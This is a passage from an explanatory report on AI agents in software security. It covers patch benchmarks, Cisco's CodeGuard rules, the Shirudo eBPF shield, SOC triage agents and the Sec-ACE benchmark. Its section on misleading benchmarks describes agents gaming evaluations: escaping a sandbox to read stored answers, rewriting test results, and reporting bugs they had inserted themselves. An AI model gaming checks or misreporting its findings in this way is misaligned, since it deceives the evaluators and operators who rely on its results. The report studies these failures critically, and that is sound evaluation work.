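Many of the 80 failures had little to do with security. In 53 cases, the system wrote an incorrectly formatted patch file that couldn't be applied to the code. A simple check before submission would have caught these errors. In another 22, the agent concentrated on stopping the memory error, and the patched program failed the test's other conditions.

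The agent is given a description of the flaw, so it doesn't have to search for it as it would in CWE-bench. It starts near the right code and can run the crashing input to see at once whether an edit has had any effect. It still has to find the cause, because the crash may result from damage done earlier, elsewhere in the program.

We can't say how many points a description is worth, because nobody in these studies has run the same agent on the same flaws with and without one. The 73% and the 67% on CWE-bench come from tests that differ in too many other ways to settle this. GPT-5.2 is much older than Opus 5.5, which makes AgenticRepair's result more impressive. But SEC-bench covers only memory errors, for which sanitizers provide an automatic alarm. The router's missing folder check wouldn't set off that alarm, since the software sends the password file without crashing. SEC-bench also tests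 a patch mainly by rerunning the original exploit, and P2Patch's results show how much that can miss.

### Why security benchmarks mislead

An agent that is good at breaking into software may also be able to cheat on a security test by breaking into the system that runs it. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented benchmark, BrokenBench. The agent is supposed to find flaws in programs inside a sandbox, but it escapes, reads the answers stored on the host computer and gets a perfect score without studying any of the programs. The paper also cites a real audit in which agents could exploit every task in some well-known benchmarks, for example by rewriting the test results.

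Agents can also pass a test by accident. In another BrokenBench example, an agent writes a small program to test its target, and the program crashes because of its own bug. The benchmark checks only for a crash, so it credits the agent with finding a vulnerability in the target. Cloudflare had a similar problem in practice when its agents reported bugs that they had put into the code themselves.

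Benchmarks also become less reliable over time, because later models may learn a project's published fixes in training and can then score well from memory. SEC-bench uses known vulnerabilities, so Fu and colleagues compared their system's 298 patches with the official ones. None was identical and few shared much text. This makes direct copying unlikely, although a model could still remember what was wrong with a program and write the fix differently. Abdelnabi and colleagues would rather update a benchmark regularly, much as statisticians revise the basket of goods in a price index.

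Finally, an average doesn't show how much an agent's work varies between runs. Anyone planning to let an agent patch a live system needs to know how bad its worst attempts are, so Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend repeated runs and reporting the worst results along with the average.

CWE-bench avoids several of these problems. It cuts its agents off from the internet, keeps 150 tasks private, rejects the projects' published patches as answers and reports four attempts per task. That makes its 67% more trustworthy than most such figures. But it doesn't test whether an agent that repairs code well is also safe to run on a company's systems, and Abdelnabi and colleagues found no benchmark that tests both. In December Cisco released its own benchmark, which Yang and Karbasi (2026) describe in *Sec-ACE*. It includes repair tasks, but an AI judge decides whether each patch works.

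### Giving security rules to coding agents

Preventing a flaw is easier than repairing it, and coding agents now write a lot of software. The rules in Cisco's Project CodeGuard, which Foundry's Detector uses to search code, also guide these agents as they write it. According to Cisco, agents can also use the rules to repair existing code. Cisco made the project open source in October 2025 and has since donated it to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

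The rules cover areas such as passwords, encryption and checking user input. A programmer can copy them into a project's folder for the coding agent to read, or connect the agent to a server where it can request the rules it needs. For instance, if someone asks for a page that looks up customers by name, the agent can fetch the rule on database queries before writing the code.

Cisco employee Thomas Bartlett reported a test of the project in *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?*. The team gave 2,717 programming requests to two agents. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5 and had the same design, but only one could look up 22 CodeGuard rules. That agent's instructions mentioned "coding guideline tools" and avoided the word "security", because a hint about security might have improved the code even without the rules. The team then ran static analysis on both sets of code and counted the warnings.

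| Set of requests | Number of requests | Warnings without rules | Warnings with rules | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's own templates | 680 | 107 | 65 | 39% |
| SecurityEval | 121 | 66 | 27 | 59% |
| CyberSecEval | 1,916 | 242 | 172 | 29% |
| All | 2,717 | 415 | 264 | 36% |

In one SecurityEval task, the agents had to write code that unpacks data sent by a user. The agent without rules used pickle, a Python format that can carry instructions as well as data, so an attacker could send a file that runs commands when the program opens it. The agent with rules used JSON, which carries only data, and rejected empty requests.

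Giving both agents the same requests was a sound way to isolate the effect of the rules, and the reductions in warnings were statistically significant in all three sets. The reductions are less dramatic when we count pieces of code instead of warnings. Most of the code had no warnings to begin with, and the share with at least one fell from about 10% to 7.5%, based on the percentages Bartlett gives for each set. The reduction was smallest in CyberSecEval, which Cisco chose partly because its code is closer to that of real projects.

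The measurement method is a bigger problem. Cisco measured the effect of its rules with static analysis, the kind of tool it criticised in June for burying useful findings in false warnings, and no security expert checked the individual results. The rules may have removed real flaws, or they may partly have taught the agent to avoid patterns that scanners flag.

The test also didn't check whether the code worked. Changing pickle to JSON is usually wise, but it would break a program that has to accept existing pickle files, and this test would still count the change as an improvement. The test didn't include a third agent told simply to write secure code, so we don't know how much the 22 rules add to that instruction. GPT-5 is now several generations old, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes without help.

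Even with those reservations, the rules take little effort to use and probably prevent some common errors. Code will still need repair, because the agent given the rules still produced 264 warnings and a company's older code was written without them.

### What this means for Cisco's patches

Mitchell reported Grieco as saying that AI writes and tests patches at Cisco, and the research makes this easy to believe. Cisco's agents may have an easier job than those in CWE-bench, because Cisco's harness finds and checks each flaw before they start repairing it. Cisco also has its own test equipment and engineers who know the products.

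Cisco's June post gives no success rate for patches, and the later total of 4,000 security fixes doesn't separate agents' patches from engineers'. The most useful figures would be the share of agent-written patches that engineers accepted unchanged and the share that later proved incomplete.

Regression tests can't fill this gap. They would catch a patch that broke the router's log page but would miss one that left a second route to the password file, unless somebody had thought to test that route. Cisco already has agents that attack its own products, so it could have them attack every new patch, as P2Patch does. Neither Mitchell nor BizTech says whether Cisco does this.

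## What protects a system before its patch is installed?

Software flaws are now attackers' most common way into an organisation, and customers often take weeks to install a patch. Shirudo, the tool that Cisco and OpenAI released in November 2026, is meant to protect systems during this wait.

### How long the patch gap lasts

The most widely quoted figures come from the *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which the American telecoms company Verizon publishes every year. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches from the year to October 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of the breaches whose starting point could be traced, up from 20% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. Stolen passwords, previously the most common way in, fell to 13%, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026).

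Verizon also looked at how quickly organisations fix the flaws on a public list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, of those attackers are known to have used. According to a Cisco blog post, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the list, and the median time to fix one was 43 days. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* gives the previous year's figure as 32 days, but calls it a mean.

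The 43-day median probably understates the wait, because it presumably covers only the flaws that were fixed. Organisations had not fully fixed about three-quarters of the flaws on the list when Verizon counted, so the median for the whole list must be longer. A government agency had also publicly marked these flaws as urgent, and less urgent ones may well wait longer.

Finding flaws faster can lengthen the queue of patches waiting to be installed. Suppose a company's IT team can install 100 patches a month and 90 new ones arrive. If arrivals rise by 50%, to 135, the backlog grows by 35 a month and reaches 420 after a year. Agents that write patches faster don't help this team, because its delays come from testing the patches and restarting the machines.

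The number of critical vulnerabilities facing the median organisation has already risen by roughly 50% in a year, according to the Center for Internet Security, citing Verizon. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that Verizon gathered its data before Anthropic released Claude Mythos. The figure therefore doesn't capture any effect the newest models have had on the backlog of unpatched vulnerabilities.

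The newly found flaws were in the software all along, so a longer queue doesn't mean products have become worse. The danger grows when attackers learn where to look from a published patch or find the flaw themselves. *Shirudo* (Bisi, 2026) describes recent cases in which several teams found the same flaw at almost the same time, so a company that keeps a flaw secret while it works on a patch can't assume nobody else knows about it.

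Cisco responded in June 2026 by changing its schedule for publishing security fixes, which had been monthly except in emergencies. Since July it has published them on the first and third Wednesdays of the month, and a week before each release it says which technologies and platforms the fixes will affect, as Axios reported. The IOS XE fixes of 5 August followed this schedule.

A finished fix now waits about a week on average for the next release day, down from about two. The advance notice also helps an office schedule a router restart. But the change shortens only Cisco's part of the patch gap. A customer who restarts equipment once a month will still do so, and by then some of the flaws will have been public for two weeks longer.

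### Blocking an attack in a running system

An office that can't restart its router until the weekend can protect it crudely by switching off the log page and losing that feature, or by putting a filter in front of the router that rejects any request containing "../". The filter has the same weakness as the bad patch in the last section, because an attacker can get past it by writing the dots in another form.

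A protection inside the running system can act when the software tries to do something harmful. If the router runs Linux, its programs can open files only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which also controls access to the network and memory. The kernel is therefore a good place to stop an attack, but changing it used to require installing a new version and restarting.

eBPF is a Linux technology that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel without a restart. Wheatley (2026), in *Cisco and OpenAI launch Shirudo open-source infrastructure shield to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks*, compares it to JavaScript, which lets a web page run new code without a restart of the browser.

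A programmer usually writes an eBPF program in C, and a compiler turns it into simple instructions called bytecode. Another program, the loader, passes the bytecode to the kernel. Before the kernel accepts it, a part of the kernel called the verifier checks the paths the program could take. The verifier rejects the program if it might never finish or might access memory it isn't allowed to use.

The kernel then attaches the program to a hook, a point in the kernel's own code, and runs the program each time it reaches that point. At some hooks, the program can return an error that makes the kernel refuse a request before carrying it out. InfoQ contrasts this with older monitoring tools, which report an event after it has happened.

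On the router, the hook could be the point where the kernel opens a file. The eBPF program would check whether the request came from the log page's software and whether the file was outside the log folder. If both were true, the kernel would refuse to open the file, which would block this attack but leave the flaw in place. Encoding the dots wouldn't help the attacker, because the kernel has already worked out which file was requested by the time the program checks it.

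Cisco's tools for this come from Isovalent, which it now owns. In 2022 Isovalent released Tetragon, an open-source program that uses eBPF to watch a running system and enforce rules on it. Users write the rules in a policy language with a limited vocabulary for specifying which events to watch, what to look for in them and what to do about a match.

Live Protect applies Tetragon to Cisco's network equipment. According to Isovalent, it gives customers a shield for a particular flaw that they can use before upgrading the device's operating system. Cisco has a special reason to want this because it maintains many devices with custom kernels, which makes patching harder, according to LWN's *Shielding running kernels against exploits with BPF* (2026).

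Shirudo is a rewrite of Tetragon without the policy language. Two of its developers, Borkmann and Fastabend (2026), say in *shirudo*, a summary of their conference talk, that they deliberately left the language out because agents "work far better with code directly". Isovalent argues in *Cisco and OpenAI introduce Shirudo* that consoles and policy languages hide a machine's details to help people, whereas an agent can read large amounts of low-level code and write more.

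The rule for the router only compares a program's name and a file's location, so a policy language could probably express it. For other flaws, the shield has to calculate something, such as whether the length of a piece of text is consistent with how it ends. An agent that writes the shield in code can include that calculation even if the policy language doesn't support it. A shield can also replace the faulty code with a corrected version, or record more detail so that the security team can recognise an attack.

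This is a good reason to let agents write code, but an operator can read a ten-line policy quickly, and the policy language's limited vocabulary also limits how much a bad policy can break. An agent can do more useful things with code, but it can also make more kinds of mistakes, and the person approving the code has to understand a program.

### From a draft to a working shield

OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo on 23 November 2026. In its press release, Cisco (2026) said that Shirudo "helps systems defend themselves at machine speed" and that people "keep the keys". The second phrase describes the software more accurately today, because nothing goes live until an operator approves it.

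An agent such as Codex first drafts the shield. The operator gives it the details of a vulnerability, and it looks for a step that the attack must take and ordinary use doesn't. Choosing that step is the hardest part. On the router, the agent might decide that the log page's software should never open the password file. But if the same software checks administrators' passwords when they log in, it needs to open that file, and the shield would lock them all out.

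To catch such mistakes, the operator first runs the shield without enforcement, so that it logs what it would have blocked but lets everything through. If Monday morning's logins appear in the log, the draft is too broad, and the agent can narrow it. The operator can also send the exploit to a test copy of the system to see whether the shield would have caught it.

The operator then signs the approved shield with a secret cryptographic key, and each protected machine holds the matching public key to check the signature. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF signing*, a valid signature shows that the code came from a trusted producer and that nobody changed it on the way. An ordinary Linux kernel still loads unsigned eBPF programs and only records the result of the check. Bisi explains that Shirudo lets only signed loaders load eBPF programs once the machine has started up.

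The operator then puts the signed shield in a registry, an online store for software packages, and the machines fetch it from there. No Shirudo program on these machines waits for incoming connections, so an intruder has one fewer target. Tetragon depends on an ordinary program to report what it detects, and an attacker who can stop that program also stops the reports, according to LWN's *Sending packets directly from BPF* (2026). The drawback of Shirudo's design is that a machine receives a shield only when it checks for one, so a company has to set its machines to check often.

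After checking the signature, the machine loads the shield and starts to enforce it. A security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), records the event. The chip has registers that software can add to but can't rewrite while the machine is running. It calculates each new value from the old one:

new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the event)

A hash is a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. An intruder with full control of the machine can therefore add events to the record but can't return it to an earlier state. The operator asks the chip for a signed copy of the register, repeats the calculation for the events that should have happened, and compares the results. If one server out of 1,000 never loaded the shield, or somebody removed it, that server's values won't match. The record can show that the shield was there but not whether it works.

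Once the company has installed the patch, the operator withdraws the shield, and the chip records that too. If the shield stayed in place, it could block something harmless, because the new version might use the file or function differently. Frontier's *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo to Govern the Patch Gap at Runtime* (2026) recommends that buyers of any such product ask who approved each shield, when it expires and how to remove it.

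### The Java4Shell demonstration

Cisco and OpenAI demonstrated Shirudo on Java4Shell, a flaw in OpenJDK, the most popular software for running Java programs. The security firm Calif had disclosed the flaw six days earlier, on 17 November. The demonstration used Elasticsearch, a Java program that companies use to search large collections of data.

The flaw is in how Java decodes Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters. If the last group is incomplete, it adds one or two "=" signs, so padded text always has a length divisible by four. The mistake is in the code that uses instructions available on some processors to decode many characters at once.

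When this code reaches the padding, it subtracts from its count of decoded bytes without checking that the count stays above zero. Calif's *Java4Shell* shows that 64 letter As followed by a single "=" are enough to trigger the error. The count drops below zero, and Java writes about 62 bytes past the end of the memory set aside for the result. With careful preparation, an attacker can use this overflow to run commands on the server.

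The attack works only on certain processors, and the attacker also has to get around a defence that places programs at random positions in memory. Condon (2026), in *Java4Shell CVE-2026-114938*, therefore judged the flaw real but comparatively hard to exploit. In Calif's tests, attackers could take over programs such as Jira and Jenkins without logging in, but had to log in first on Elasticsearch.

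For the demonstration, the team had Codex write a shield that adds an input check to Java's Base64 decoder. They attached it to a running copy of Elasticsearch and tried the exploit. The shield rejected the input, and Elasticsearch kept running without a restart. In *Linux patches can take weeks, and OpenAI and Cisco built Shirudo*, Zorz (2026) pointed out that the tool's builders also ran the test and set its conditions.

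The test shows that the method can work on real software. An agent wrote a shield for a serious new flaw, and the shield stopped an exploit against a large program that people use.

One successful test can't show how often the method works. A tool that worked on only half of all flaws would have an even chance of passing a single test, and a company can choose which test to publish. From one success in one attempt, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is above 5%. If the team had picked twenty flaws in advance and blocked attacks on all of them, the same calculation would put the minimum at about 86%. According to Frontier, Cisco also reports that Shirudo blocked attacks on a flaw in the programming language PHP, so there are two examples, both from the same source.

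Java4Shell may also have been easy to shield against. Calif's trigger has 65 characters, which breaks Base64's rule about length. A shield could enforce that rule on padded text and reject the trigger without rejecting anything a well-behaved program would send. Zorz doesn't say exactly what Codex's check tested, but it could have tested this. Shields are much harder to get right for flaws like the router's, where the attacker and the login page both request the same file.

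Blocking one exploit is also weak evidence that a shield works, because the shield may miss other ways to use the flaw, as many patches in the P2Patch study did. The published accounts describe only one exploit attempt against Elasticsearch.

The timing is more encouraging. If the team started when Calif disclosed the flaw, it published a demonstration within six days, compared with Verizon's 43 days for a typical fix. But a demonstration needs only one working machine, while the 43 days include updating whole organisations. The team may also have known about the flaw before the public did. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Cisco and OpenAI test Shirudo, an AI-assisted shield for Linux* (2026) noted that the companies hadn't published how long it took to turn the details of the flaw into a shield ready for review. Wheatley writes that agents can deploy signed shields in "milliseconds", which could only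 describe the last step, after a person has tested and approved the shield.

Elasticsearch's users also had other ways to protect themselves by then. Oracle and the OpenJDK project released patches on the day of the disclosure, along with settings that avoid the problem without a patch, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-114938* (2026). Java normally reads such settings when a program starts, so both options would have required a restart. Shirudo's advantage in this case was that it didn't need one.

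Even that advantage may depend on setting up the shields in advance. Bisi describes Shirudo's Java shields as add-ons that Java loads when a program starts, if configured to do so. That doesn't fit easily with attaching a shield to an Elasticsearch process that is already running. A company that wants to protect its Java programs this way would need to know whether it has to restart them first.

### Where shields fall short

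Shirudo wasn't ready for production when it came out, and its developers label it a pre-release version. A protected machine needs a TPM 2.0 chip and a Linux kernel with Shirudo's own changes. Shirudo is supposed to help companies postpone the slow work of testing and installing a new kernel and restarting every machine, but most would have to do that work to adopt it, because they use a standard kernel from their Linux supplier.

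They would have to do this only once and could then load many shields without a restart, but a company that waits until it is under attack will be too late to use Shirudo. The setup makes sense for a company with thousands of servers and a team that maintains its own kernels, but much less for the school district in Hintz's forecast. Small organisations will probably benefit first from products like Live Protect, where the manufacturer prepares the kernel and writes the shield.

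A shield can also block legitimate use. Running it first without enforcement reduces this risk, but the operator sees only the requests made during the trial. If accounts staff download a special log on the last day of each month, a two-day trial in the middle of the month would miss it. A longer trial would catch more mistakes but leave the system unprotected for longer. The trial also has to use the system's real workload, as MoveTheNeedle.news points out, because a public search service gets a much wider range of requests than an internal one running the same software.

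The operator can weigh the harm of enforcing a shield too early against the harm of enforcing it too late. If the flaw lets anyone on the internet take over the router, a short trial is enough, because losing the log page for a day does less harm than a takeover. If an attacker first needs a password, as with Elasticsearch, the trial can run longer. The operator can remove a shield that causes trouble at once, whereas undoing a bad patch may take another restart.

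Some flaws can't be shielded because there is nowhere to attach the shield. Protopopov (2026) explains in *Scaling BPF LSM hooks and error injection across the kernel* that an eBPF program has two ways to change what the kernel does. It can use security hooks, the points where the kernel already checks whether an action, such as opening a file, is allowed. It can also use error injection, a testing feature that makes a function report failure without doing its job.

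Neither covers the whole kernel. Protopopov, who works for Cisco, says many parts, including many device drivers and some of the networking code, have no such protection. Error injection works only on a short list of functions, because forcing others to fail could leave the kernel in a broken state. For example, a function could stop halfway and never release a resource that other programs are waiting for. A recent proposal called killswitch would let people alter any function, but Protopopov thinks it would be too hard to control.

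An operator can sometimes block an earlier step. If the flaw is in a rarely used network protocol, a shield at an existing hook could stop programs from opening connections that use it. This does no harm on a machine that never uses the protocol, but it isn't practical if the whole company depends on it. Developers can add more hooks, but only in a new kernel, so a hook has to be in place before anyone finds the flaw it would help block. LWN's report on Cisco's work similarly concluded that the technique could greatly speed up the response to kernel flaws but needs more hooks to be fully effective.

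Shields also can't stop attacks on flaws the defender doesn't know about. One reason Thomas Graf, Cisco's chief technology officer for security, gives for using Shirudo is that attackers now exploit a growing number of flaws before anyone discloses them. But somebody has to discover such a flaw, perhaps by noticing an attack, before an agent can write a shield for it, so in those cases Shirudo protects later targets.

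The last objection is that running code in the kernel is dangerous. A faulty app usually crashes alone, but anyone who controls the kernel controls the whole machine. eBPF relies on the verifier to keep bad programs out, and Voss lists mistakes in the verifier going back to 2017. In one from 2026, the verifier calculated that a value was zero when it was a different number in the running program, so a program could write to memory outside its limits. Attackers also use eBPF to hide in systems they have already broken into, according to Synacktiv's *LinkPro*.

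Shirudo's signatures solve part of this problem well. Attackers who exploit the verifier need to load a program of their own, which is harder on a machine that accepts only signed loaders. In this respect, a machine with Shirudo could be safer than an ordinary Linux server. But the signing key becomes valuable, because anyone who steals it can put code into every protected kernel.

An intruder might also try to remove the shields. Linux developer Christian Brauner told a 2026 conference that Linux needs a way to stop anyone from removing eBPF security programs or tampering with their data, according to LWN's *Securing BPF LSMs against tampering* (2026). Borkmann and Fastabend say that Shirudo seals its own components against such tampering, even by someone with administrator rights. Outside testers would need to attack it to find out how well this works.

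Neither the signature nor the verifier shows whether a shield is correct. The verifier would accept a program that makes the machine useless by refusing every request to open a file, because such a program finishes quickly and stays within its memory. The operator's trial and approval are therefore the main protection against an agent's mistakes, but an operator with dozens of shields to review may start approving them too quickly.

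Shields also create a queue of work, because somebody has to test, monitor and later remove each one. A company that feels safe behind its shields may put off patching. Bisi and Frontier both stress that Shirudo doesn't replace patching, since the flaw stays in the software and an attacker may find a way to reach it that the shield doesn't cover.

Cisco and OpenAI hope to reduce the work by publishing tested shields alongside announcements of new flaws, so that each company doesn't have to start from scratch. Each company would still have to test a shared shield on its own systems, because a rule that suits one company's Elasticsearch server could block searches at another. Attackers could also read the shields and learn roughly where each flaw is, as they do from published patches.

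## Can agents detect intrusions and respond to attacks?

A shield blocks attacks on one known flaw but doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, so the SOC still has to detect and respond to the break-in. Agents can take over much of the reading and sorting this involves. There is little evidence that they do it well in a working SOC, and much of it comes from companies that sell the agents.

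### One alert, from login to recovery

Suppose an accountant's account logs in at 2.10 a.m. from a country where the company has no office. Ten minutes later it starts sending 30 gigabytes of files to an outside address. A detection rule flags the combination, and the alert joins a long queue. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), analysts in large security operations process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and hardly any are confirmed as break-ins.

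The analyst first collects evidence on whether the accountant approved the login on a phone, whether the laptop has connected before, what was in the files, and whether the outside address has contacted other accounts. This evidence is spread across different products. Yannis Steiakogiannakis, an engineer at Cisco, wrote that response times depend mostly on how long it takes to collect the information, and much less on the analysis.

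During Cisco Live in Las Vegas, Cisco engineers built an agent called AIM to investigate security incidents. It runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. According to Cisco, an analyst gives AIM an incident number, and it fetches the related detections from Cisco XDR, a product that links warnings from different security tools. AIM then retrieves recorded network traffic and searches the logs in Splunk, a log-analysis platform that Cisco owns. It uses each result to choose the next search, and repeats a search that covered the wrong period. Within a few minutes, it gives the analyst a written report.

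One of the alerts warned of Angler, a criminal toolkit that has been defunct since about 2016. AIM found that an iPhone had requested a podcast and the server had redirected it to an encrypted connection. The podcast's web address contained a random-looking string, which had set off an old firewall rule. The engineers then checked the traffic and logs by hand and reached the same conclusion.

A person still decides which records the agent may read and whether those records support its account of events. Mistakes at this stage affect every later step. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, which found that summaries a model wrote without human help often omitted critical details or got facts wrong. If a summary omits that the accountant is at a conference abroad, the login looks much more suspicious than it is.

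Splunk says its Triage Agent investigates alerts as they arrive, so the analyst opens each one to find a verdict, the reasons for it and suggested next steps. In this case, the agent might call the login an attack because somebody sent the accountant's phone eleven approval requests before one succeeded. The analyst can accept that verdict or look further. Dismissing a real theft may give the intruder weeks inside the network, while investigating an innocent login wastes perhaps half an hour.

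In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent investigated 475 attacks and 319 false alarms. It caught 461 of the attacks (97%) and rejected 234 of the false alarms (73%). According to the paper, experienced analysts typically catch 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. Those ranges come from general operational data, so they don't show how analysts would have done on the same cases.

The agent's results would look different in a real queue, because 60% of the benchmark's cases were attacks. If only ten in every 1,000 alerts were attacks, an agent with the same error rates would catch nearly all ten but also escalate about 264 of the 990 harmless alerts. Only about one in 28 escalated alerts would be real, though analysts would still be spared more than 700 investigations. Performance also varied by attack type. On password guessing, the agent caught 99.3% of attacks but rejected only 61%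 of false alarms, which is a poor rate for a SOC that gets many login alerts.

If the verdict is "attack", an agent can recommend containing it by ending the session, locking the account and blocking the outside address, or take these steps itself if the company allows it. At 100 megabits per second, sending 30 gigabytes takes 40 minutes, so an approval that arrives an hour later saves none of the files.

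The harm from a wrong decision depends on the action. Mistakenly locking the account keeps one accountant from working for a morning, while disconnecting the file server stops the whole finance department. A company could reasonably let an agent end a single suspicious session on its own but require it to ask before disconnecting the server, provided its permissions enforce that limit.

Recovery starts with finding out how the intruder got in and whether they left a way back (a "persistence mechanism"), such as a hidden account or a program that restarts every night. *SecRespond* (2026) tested agents on computers that attackers had already compromised and compared them with a conventional scanner. The scanner scored 50% on vulnerabilities but 2.1% on persistence. The agents did better on average across the four areas compared, because they could examine the machine and connect traces from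 different files. They also explained the causes and proposed repairs, which the scanner couldn't do.

A person still decides when the file server is safe to use again and what to tell customers whose data the intruder took. If the agent overlooks one hidden account, the intruder may use it to get back in the day after the company restores everything.

Even a perfect agent wouldn't remove every delay. Cisco surveyed 8,000 security practitioners for *Relentless Defense* (2026), asking what would have made the biggest difference in their last incident. Six in ten named an organisational problem, such as disconnected teams, scattered data or missing skills. An agent can help with scattered data, but it can't settle who has the authority to shut down the finance server at 2:30 a.m.

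### What Cisco launched in 2026

Cisco sells agents for most of these steps through Splunk. In September 2025, Cisco said it would release the Triage Agent the following year. In March 2026, Cisco (2026) presented it as one of six agents, only one of which was already available to customers. The table compares the six agents' status in March with the agents listed in Splunk's documentation by September 2026.

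| Agent | Task | Status in March | Documentation by September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware Threat Reversing | Explains suspicious scripts | Available | Listed |
| SOP | Turns a written procedure into a response plan | Due in April or May | Listed |
| Triage | Investigates alerts and gives verdicts | Due in June | Apparently part of a new "AI SOC analyst" |
| Automation Builder | Builds automated sequences of response steps | Due in June | Listed |
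| Detection Builder | Writes and tests detection rules | Test version due in June | Listed |
| Guided Response | Suggests and runs response actions | Test version due in June | Apparently part of the "AI SOC analyst" |

Within about six months, Cisco had delivered most of what it announced, but with restrictions. The agents run only in Splunk's cloud service. The AI SOC analyst, which covers everything from detection to response, comes only with the Premier edition, and customers have to ask Splunk to switch it on. In *From AI Assistance to Agentic Action*, Splunk promised versions "soon" for companies that run its software on their own machines. Telecompaper's *Cisco introduces AWS SecOps agents based on Splunk operations suite* reported that Cisco also announced Splunk security agents for Amazon cloud customers on 1 December.

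According to UC Today, agents in Cloud Control, the platform they share with a customer's staff, submit recommendations to a queue with reasons and a confidence score, and a person reviews each one before anything changes. *Five takeaways from the Cisco Live keynotes* (Kerravala, 2026) describes a demonstration in which an assistant traced a network fault to a wrongly connected cable and proposed a fix. The operator could let the agent apply that fix itself the next time. Patel called this the "autonomy dial".

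The demonstration was about a cable, though, and involved no deception. An intruder who knows that the company automatically trusts logins from a certain hotel can use that hotel's network. A response that has worked fifty times on honest mistakes may therefore fail the first time someone tries to exploit it.

In June, Cloud Control was open only to selected customers in the United States. The release notes that Cisco (2026) publishes for the platform show how it developed:

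- On 30 June it gained access to Splunk's data and AI assistant.
- On 25 August it became generally available, but only for managing infrastructure in the United States. Agents could now run a customer's automated workflows during an investigation, as a test feature.
- On 17 November customers could connect Cisco's network access system and set up automatic quarantine for compromised devices.

The notes also list a fault that affects investigations, in which Splunk's assistant sometimes writes a search containing a command that the connection to Splunk can't run. Cisco offers no workaround.

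OpenAI's Codex has a smaller role than "built in" suggests. Fierce Network's *Cisco Live* explains that it powers App Builder, which turns a customer's plain-language description into a working app. A SOC could use App Builder to make a page that shows every login from abroad, but Codex doesn't investigate the logins. App Builder is part of Cloud Control Studio, and the release notes up to 24 November don't record its launch. Cisco says its engineers used Codex to build Cloud Control in four months, so by 24 November Codex had contributed more to building the platform than to running it.

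### Cisco's test of security agents

On 2 December 2026 Cisco's AI research group released Sec-ACE, a benchmark that tests agents on attack and defence. It has 1,294 tasks in four families, and Yang and Karbasi report results for 28 models.

In a capture-the-flag task, the agent solves a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Cisco took 850 of these tasks from competitions held between 2023 and 2026. In the exploitation tasks, the agent breaks into running systems, including one that reproduces the flaw behind the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, according to Antipov (2026), in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*. In the defence tasks, which are the closest to SOC work, the agent studies records from Windows computers, reconstructs what an intruder did or analyses a phishing campaign, and then answers questions. In the repair tasks, it patches published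 vulnerabilities in real projects.

| Family | Size | How Cisco grades it | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | 850 tasks | Exact match with the flag | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% |
| Exploitation | 229 tasks | Flag found or objective completed | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% |
| Defence | 37 scenarios, 325 questions | Answer key | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% |
| Repair | 178 tasks | AI judge compares the patch with the published advisory | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% |

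For repairs, Cisco also reports whether a known exploit still works and whether the patch passes the project's hidden tests, where these exist. These results are a useful check on the judge, which might approve a patch that only looks right.

No model led every family, just as the best agent in CWE-bench changed with the type of weakness. The models' average cost per capture-the-flag task ranged from 6 cents to $3.84, and the cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, solved 63.4% of the tasks, more than the three most expensive models.

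The agents scored well on defence but still made many errors. If every question counts equally, Opus 5.5 got about 76 of the 325 questions wrong. No model got more than 64.3% right on questions about hunting for threats in Windows records. An agent like this used on the accountant's laptop would probably misread some of the evidence.

The test is also too small to separate models with similar scores. If the 325 questions were independent, chance could move a score of 76.6% by about five percentage points in either direction. But each scenario has about nine questions, and an agent that misunderstands an incident will probably get several of them wrong. If each scenario counted as a single question, the margin would be about 14 points, and the true margin is somewhere between the two.

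Ten of the 28 models in the ranking have no results on offensive tasks, in eight cases because the provider refused such tasks or doesn't serve them. These ten have seven of the eight best defence scores. We would expect them to have about three if missing offensive results were unrelated to defence scores.

Cisco couldn't measure how well these models attack, so the missing results don't show that they are bad at it. Providers have little reason to block defensive work, such as reading a login record to work out which account an intruder used first. For that, the model needs to understand how attacks work but doesn't have to carry one out. The pattern probably arises because the companies with the strictest limits on offensive work also make some of the strongest models. Refusing attacks wouldn't itself make a model a better defender.

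Refusals affect the other results too. Even models that Cisco could test on attacks sometimes refused to break into the live systems, according to Yam News's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化* (2026), so the exploitation scores reflect refusals as well as skill. A model without offensive results also could not have led every family, which makes the lack of an overall winner less surprising.

Cisco created Sec-ACE and also sells security agents. The finding that no one model is best for everything suits Cisco, whose June press release advertised Cloud Control's "right mix" of specialised and frontier models. Cisco has also released its own AI model, although in Cisco's announcement Ashish Goel of Stanford says the company is well placed to maintain a benchmark independently of model developers. However, Sec-ACE's code and tasks are public, so others can repeat the tests and look for bias.

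Sec-ACE also tests models in a simple general-purpose harness, so it doesn't show how well the Splunk agents work. It covers only part of the accountant's case, because the agent starts with a known incident. The agent doesn't have to pick one attack out of a thousand harmless alerts or decide whether to disconnect a server.

### Studies of analysts working with AI

The best evidence on how AI affects analysts comes from two randomised trials, both with close ties to a vendor. Whether agents stop more intrusions in a working SOC is still an open question.

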